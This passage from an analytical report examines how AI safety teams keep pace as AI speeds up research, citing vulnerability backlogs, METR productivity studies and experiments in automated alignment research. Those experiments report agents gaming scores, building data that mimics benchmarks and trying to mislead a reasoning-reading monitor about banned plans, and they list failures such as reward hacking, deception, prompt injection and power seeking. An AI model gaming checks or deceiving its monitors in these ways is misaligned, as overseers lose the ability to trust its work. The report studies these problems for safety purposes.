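The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a reason to expect this in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Customers, investors and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Organizations become reliable by doing things the same way each time, which makes them hard to change. When an organization does change something central, such as who has authority, it loses tested routines and for a while faces some of the risks of a new organization. Hannan and Freeman concluded that industries change largely because new organizations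 replace old ones.

They also defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. By that definition, an AI company that reorganizes every six months has high inertia if its bottleneck changes every two months.

Hannan and Freeman's argument implies that oversight teams would be harder to change than product teams, because oversight teams are supposed to be reliable and accountable. A company can more easily try out a new way of designing a feature, and drop it if it fails, than a new way of approving dangerous experiments. But Hannan and Freeman were writing about whole organizations and did not test the idea on teams within them.

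Budgets also tend to resist change. *Corporate Capital Allocation* (2011), by Dan Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo, found that companies lean toward equal shares when they divide capital among business units, and that experienced managers did the same in experiments. How much a business received therefore depended partly on how many units the company had. In the last section's worked example, the balanced split put eight-ninths of the staff on review. A manager who leans toward equal shares would give review much less than that, even if they had nothing against it. The finding also suggests that a company with one safety team and nine product teams may give safety less than a company that divides the same people into three safety teams and seven product teams.

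Neither the Census study nor the executive survey compares control functions, such as audit, compliance and risk management, with the operating units they check, which would be more relevant to AI safety teams. The Census questionnaire asked separately about AI in quality control, in environmental and safety compliance, and in operating tasks such as production scheduling and logistics. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into one index for their main results, but someone might be able to use the Census data to compare these functions. That comparison would still show only how much AI each function used, not how fast people shifted their effort when the bottleneck changed.

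### Scientific ideas that still need testing

AI has also begun to move the bottleneck in science from having ideas to testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove this bottleneck. In theoretical computer science, programs such as Lean can check a proof automatically, but a clinical trial still takes time, even though AI can help to find suitable patients by reading medical records.

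*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. It argues that physical evidence, trust and institutions with the authority to answer for a decision are among the things that remain scarce. A laboratory can't get more of these by moving its programmers to another team. Some bottlenecks in oversight are similar, such as an outside evaluator's access to a model or a regulator's power to demand documents.

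### Software flaws that are cheap to find and slow to fix

In software security, fixing flaws has fallen behind finding them. In about the first month of Project Glasswing, some 50 partner organizations found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22. By then, Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the limiting steps.

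Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes running totals of vulnerability reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, recorded the May counts, and Anthropic (2026) has since published the November counts.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
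| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

A second queue forms before candidates are reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. That left at least 28,000 that had gone to neither a reviewer nor a maintainer.

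The counts are imperfect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the company's own records about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the ledger. The dashboard probably also misses some patches, because maintainers release some without an announcement. Even if maintainers had patched twice as many flaws as the dashboard counts, Anthropic would still have reported about four times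 as many as they fixed.

Anthropic noticed the new bottleneck within about six weeks of starting the project, but had not removed it more than five months later. It still named human triage (sorting real flaws from false alarms) as the limiting step for its reports. It was working with six outside firms, the same number as in May, though those firms may have added staff.

Companies that fix their own code have been faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Claude model, and that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a business can tell its own engineers to fix its code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

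The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were already overloaded before Glasswing began. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and people sent in AI-written reports hoping to get paid. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg first added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

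Stenberg's last measure reduced the number of reports instead of adding people to read them. Limiting input is often the only quick option for a small team, but in this case it also ended payment for good reports. A better tool for finding vulnerabilities does not necessarily remove the need to check its reports. When Stenberg later accepted an offer to have Mythos Preview examine curl, the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Garrity, only one was real, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug.

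### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, strained every step from discovery to repair. The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among that month's AI-discovered flaws.

PHP's developers planned to release fixes for the security flaws on Thursday, October 22, and the people who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep quiet until then. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) recounts how details leaked in several places on October 20, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. The rumors were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the practical details, and they left out the stopgap that would have worked.

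Attackers may have started earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes the early reports, which the head of the security company Chainguard had used to justify shipping fixes before the agreed date. In the December article, Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted.

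Once the PHP patches were out, website operators became the bottleneck. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it. Many servers were running outdated versions. If operators had made an inventory of their software in a quiet month, they would have saved much of that day.

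The longest delay came much earlier. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about one bug for two years. In October, urgency brought forward the release of a nearly finished fix by one day. Urgency helped where people only had to decide to act sooner, but much less where they had to find out which servers they were running.

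### Teams of dozens or hundreds

Electrification took decades partly because factories had to put up new buildings and wait for the price of electricity to fall. A fifty-person safety team at an AI company can rearrange its work without doing either, so that timescale doesn't apply to it. The Census results are averages over thousands of plants, so they don't predict what one team will do. In a team of thirty, two resignations or one very good manager could matter more than anything the survey measured.

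Output is likely to dip in AI safety and governance teams too, because somebody has to redesign the work and teach the newcomers, and small teams have few people to spare. Old checks may also lapse. The old plants in the Census study lost much of their productivity this way, so when a safety team moves to a new bottleneck, its managers need to know which of its former checks have stopped.

Whatever an organization's size, it matters whether the team that finds a problem can also fix it. A security team that can change its own company's code is in the same position as Mozilla. An outside evaluator, or a safety researcher who has to ask a product team for a fix, is like someone reporting flaws to a busy volunteer, and finding problems faster may only add to the backlog of whoever has to fix them.

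The largest difference between factories and AI safety teams is how long a redesign stays useful. Factory owners who switched to unit drive could expect to benefit for decades. Suppose a safety team completes 100 checks a month, and a redesign lowers that to 80 for three months and then raises it to 120. The team breaks even after six months. If the bottleneck moves again after four, the team has completed 40 fewer checks than it would have without the redesign, and it has to start another. A team in that position is less like a factory than an emergency service, which keeps spare crews because it can't know where the next call will come from.

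## Surveys and measurements inside AI companies

AI companies hold the information about which steps of their work AI has sped up. Studies of factories can't show this. Anthropic has published some of this information, and in autumn 2026 it let METR, the non-profit evaluator, see much more in private.

### Code written at Anthropic

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in the roughly fifteen months after the company released an early version of its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code. The eightfold rise in code per person that Kwa analyzed is just as recent, since output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

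Lines of code measure how much code enters the codebase, but not whether it was worth writing. Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes added far more to Anthropic's output than to its progress on its top priorities.

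For oversight, the line count is more useful than this suggests, because it is a rough guide to how much code reviewers have to read, including unnecessary code. Anthropic has responded partly by automating review. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users.

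That is a good result, given that Anthropic's engineers had let all of those bugs through. But the test covered only bugs that caused an incident and somebody later traced. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and people have to spend time on each one. The bugs were also in a product, where users notice failures. If a bug in a safety test makes a model look safer than it is, there may be no incident to trace.

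Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment, which the theory section identified as a likely bottleneck once AI does the routine work. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a session in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore getting better at spotting wrong turns, but they still usually can't improve on a researcher's strong choices.

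### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of a METR trial in which developers badly misjudged the effect of AI.

In that trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' estimates of the effect were too favorable by 40 percentage points on average, so they must have believed AI was saving them about a fifth of their time.

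METR began a second trial with newer tools that August and published the results in February (METR, 2026). A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, developers from the first | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

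Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI. The same problem would distort a trial that compared safety and capability teams. The team that depended more on AI would hold back more of its work, so the results would understate its gains by more.

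Even people who judge their speed correctly may overestimate how much more they achieve. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it no longer takes far too long to make.

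Only about 2% of the people emailed about METR's survey responded, while METR's own staff and their contacts were much more likely to. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than relying on self-assessment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group survey Anthropic's staff, managers and leaders, partly because Anthropic has not made clear how much weight it gives to its own polls.

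A much smaller survey, of 16 Anthropic staff, mattered more because the company used it to argue that a model was safe. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on the survey to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The average was 152%, or about 115% without the highest answer. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

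The review also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This matters for the reallocation lag too, because reviewers can fall behind long before a model can replace a researcher.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies less on what employees believe about themselves. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had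 turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A combined index of many benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team did not reach its main conclusion unanimously.

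If the central estimate is right, models now improve more during a delay in oversight than they used to. The invented company in the first section took 112 days to respond to a new bottleneck. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in those 112 days as they used to in 224. With METR's lower and upper figures, the equivalent would be about 146 or 336 days. A safety team would have to respond faster to avoid falling further behind than before.

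Anthropic's staff report more acceleration than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and the result may be useless. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many ideas they would previously have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

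METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on both inputs:

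progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Progress doubles if labor and computing power both double, but rises by only 46% if labor alone doubles, so AI's help to researchers would explain slightly less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below 50%. Arguably, AI should get credit for both increases if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful.

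Who gets the computing power matters more for safety teams than who gets the credit. If the same equation applied to them, a safety team whose researchers became twice as productive without getting more computing power would speed up by 46%, while a capability team that got both the productivity gain and more computing power would double its pace. The gap would be smaller for safety work that needs few experiments.

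The assessment gives no separate figures for different stages of model training, so it can't show which steps have become slow. METR saw details of the bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for capability research, since a list of bottlenecks would show competitors where to invest. Details of where review or monitoring is slow would be less useful to competitors, but they might help intruders. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capability progress from accelerating further over the next year.

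Imprecise measurements can also delay noticing, the first stage of the lag. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. A company that waits for clear evidence that a threshold has been crossed may therefore lose months to measurement alone.

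### The missing comparison

These figures don't show whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that this was unclear, and nobody appears to have published a comparison since. Anthropic's poll of 130 staff covered several research teams, but the company published only one median for all of them.

METR's survey incidentally provides the nearest thing to a comparison. METR's own staff, who do oversight work, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that their tasks may be different, or that they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. Either would be expected if AI helps oversight less. But METR leans weakly towards another explanation, that its staff give more realistic answers because they know from the 2025 trial how easily people overestimate how much AI helps. Evaluators at one non-profit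 are also a poor stand-in for the safety teams at an AI company.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The one public figure on computing power so far comes from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This doesn't show that safety teams are short of compute, because much of their work needs little of it. Because the figure covers a single week, it also can't show whether the share rose when new safety problems appeared. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but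 Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Metrics that could settle it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four of them would help most with comparing safety and capability teams. The ratings in the table come from Chan and colleagues. Sensitivity means how much a company might lose by sharing the data.

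| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys by team | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of task | High | Low |
| Researcher time | The share of working time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects by level of review | Flaws in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it, and when the flaws came to light | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
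| Distribution of computing power | The share used for each activity | Moderate to high | High |

Staff surveys are the easiest method, since most companies already have a way to run them. Companies could ask staff how many hours AI saves them on a task and how their daily work has changed. Because the aim is to compare teams, exaggeration would matter less than in a survey meant to measure the true speedup. But it would cancel out only if both teams exaggerated equally, and the low answers from METR's staff suggest that some groups are more skeptical than others. Surveys can also miss new tasks, such as reading agents' logs, which may take up much of the time that AI saves.

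Time tracking would give the most direct evidence of people moving to a new bottleneck. Chan and colleagues imagine software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, for example as writing code or reviewing an agent's work. Staff may reasonably object to this, and the software can't distinguish careful reading from staring at a page. In the invented company, time tracking would have shown 24 engineers starting to check RL environments in May, but not that they were still learning or that output had fallen.

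Defect rates could show whether the checking works. The company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests or analyses of experiments, and record who reviewed each item, how thoroughly, and what flaws were found later. This is the hardest of the four, because people disagree about what counts as a flaw in a research result, and much work is partly human and partly AI. Simple comparisons could also mislead, because if reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes, closely reviewed work may have more flaws than work that nobody read. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which ordinary changes receive a second review.

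Companies already track computing power closely, so the main task in measuring safety's share of it is deciding which uses count as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its user, model and hours of chip time, mainly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in capability research. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That accuracy might be enough to confirm a large cut in capability research but is probably too coarse to track a safety share that is itself about 6%.

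Outsiders can't collect most of this data without a company's help. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets but hide the differences between companies that might show which way of organizing safety work adapts fastest.

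A company that wanted to measure its reallocation lag would need more frequent data than a quarterly survey provides. A lag of 112 days might show up in only one or two rounds, and the company could not tell whether the time was lost in noticing the change, deciding what to do or training people. Code reviews, computing jobs and staff transfers usually leave dated records, so the company may be able to study a past shift without waiting for new data. It could take a bottleneck that moved in early 2026 and work out when each team responded, much as Anthropic went back over its old bugs.

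## Experiments in automating safety research

Staff surveys and counts of merged code give only a rough idea of which parts of safety research AI can take over. Since spring 2026, researchers have tested this more directly, some by giving AI agents a safety problem and scoring their solutions, others by asking models to judge research plans. Much of this work comes from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.

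### Anthropic's project of spring 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents shared their findings on a forum, and a server scored each idea. People may face the same difficulty once models know more than their human supervisors do.

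The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70% by learning from the weak teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. Nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97 on a chat dataset. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

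People still supplied the research question, the score, the correct answers used to calculate it, and a hand-tuned baseline for the agents to beat. The correct answers matter most, because a team supervising a model more knowledgeable than itself would not have them. The agents therefore worked on a version of the problem that people could already grade.

### Ten failures that have benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to ten kinds of misbehavior that already had benchmarks, or standard tests. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the misbehavior out of it. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the best method closed.

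| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
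| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

Each run began with four agents that surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web and chose a method. It had to write a short paper about the method before seeing any results, so that it could not later adjust the explanation to fit them. A monitoring model checked the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate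 program scored it, and the result went onto the forum. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, starting each time with a file of notes on what it had tried.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score 60%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero, so the agents could not score well by fixing one narrow behavior.

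Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $1,200 for eight hours.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

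The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could see their scores and try again, roughly 150 times per failure, while each human idea got one attempt. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities.

The most striking figures are for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% is the agents' best result averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which means the best human proposal probably closed about two-thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They propose a division of labor in which people choose or build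 the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that experienced researchers add little by choosing the agents' direction on problems like these. But all the agents had read the same published research, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, so they depended heavily on work people had already done.

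### How well the fixes held up

For each failure, the experiment kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and their top method improved the model's score on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some of these closely resembled the visible ones. For example, the hidden benchmark for power seeking used different games from the same collection. The fixes also helped with almost every failure on a harder check, Petri, in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters.

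A further experiment came closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test. No one checked whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

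The check for side effects missed moderate damage because it used only 200 prompts and could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten of the main fixes made models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but these fixes still passed.

A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some attempts did more than one). None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning. The model behind the agents tends to reveal such plans there, but Anthropic warns that future models might not. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor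 missed.

### Building tests and checking results

For failures like these, finding a fix no longer takes much of a researcher's time, so the bottleneck moves to the work before and after it, including building the tests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark, and they note that people must keep revising benchmarks as models improve. Some failures are new, rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured, so they have no benchmark and an agent has no score to improve. A larger test of instruction-following would be routine to write by comparison, and Anthropic would have learned more about the ten fixes from it than from another hundred methods.

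Somebody also has to check the results. If a researcher spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 attempts, reading them all would take ten working weeks. In practice people would read only the best few, and would have to trust a monitor to filter the rest.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes three case studies in which researchers had trouble even when they did read the output. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The metrics also often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, and the agents sometimes cheated brazenly, though it was hard to predict when. Checking may therefore need people who know the subject well.

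Good measures may also become slower to use. The small models took half an hour to train, so agents could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would allow fewer attempts per week. Computing power could then become the bottleneck before human checking does.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Many safety questions have no benchmark, and people have to decide which research is worth doing before anyone knows how it will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals on questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a test's designers had not thought of. Most of the questions came from real fellowship projects.

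Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. The test is to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred in each of the remaining 92 pairs, which were made from 50 proposals.

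| Who judged | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Other researchers, estimated over 85 pairs | 77% |
| Other researchers, on the 50 pairs that one person had scored in full | 83% |
| Fable 5, the best of the models tested | 60% |
| All the other models | Too close to 50% to tell from guessing |

Because the sample is small, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and the human estimate has a similar one. Fable 5 could therefore be little better than chance or not far behind the researchers. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. This fault looks easier to fix than a general lack of judgment.

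However, general ability did not seem to help much. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this one. The lowest score was about 41%, though with so few pairs, that model may only have been guessing.

The experts' disagreements with one another are a bigger problem for anyone relying on their labels. Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly more than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among the 65 of 353 comparisons that researchers judged with strong confidence after a discussion. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different views about what would work or what matters. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and experienced people may do much worse on an ordinary batch of proposals.

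Haste may explain part of this. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The models could not search the web and wrote little before answering. Nobody tested the experts' judgments by carrying out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

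### Judgment when results come back quickly

Models do much better at research judgment when they can try things and see a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of its lead in computing efficiency is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

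TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills, so their results don't show that capability research is easier to judge than safety research. They fit the simpler explanation that models are good at choosing the next experiment when earlier ones give clear feedback, but poor at choosing a direction without it. Safety teams do both kinds of work. If this explanation is right, turning a vague safety worry into a test also makes much of the judgment that follows easier to automate.

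Models are not yet a good substitute for experienced people on work that nobody can score automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A company also can't solve the problem just by collecting more studies. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and human researchers share biases too. Ten studies that seem to confirm one another may therefore all rest on one error, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment can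 fail if its writers misjudge how closely the studies are linked. A reviewer must understand how the studies were done to find these links, and the low agreement in TASTE suggests that several reviewers would be safer than one.

### What the experiments leave out

None of the experiments involved a safety organization changing its staffing. The 28 researchers proposed training methods, and the ten raters in TASTE scored proposals that a model had written, but nobody moved to a new job because agents had taken over the old one. The results can't show whether managers would notice that agents had taken over work, or use the freed time to build benchmarks.

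These experiments suggest that the bottleneck can move suddenly. On failures with good benchmarks, the agents overtook the best human ideas within about a working day. Nobody has measured how long researchers who used to run such experiments take to become good at designing benchmarks or judging proposals. The TASTE raters had up to four years of experience and still often disagreed, so a few weeks of training is unlikely to teach someone to judge proposals well.

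## Two cases from 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI redirect work to safety and security

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their capability work to address safety and security problems. Both later published accounts with dates, so these cases give some idea of how long the stages of the reallocation lag take.

### Anthropic freezes its training environments

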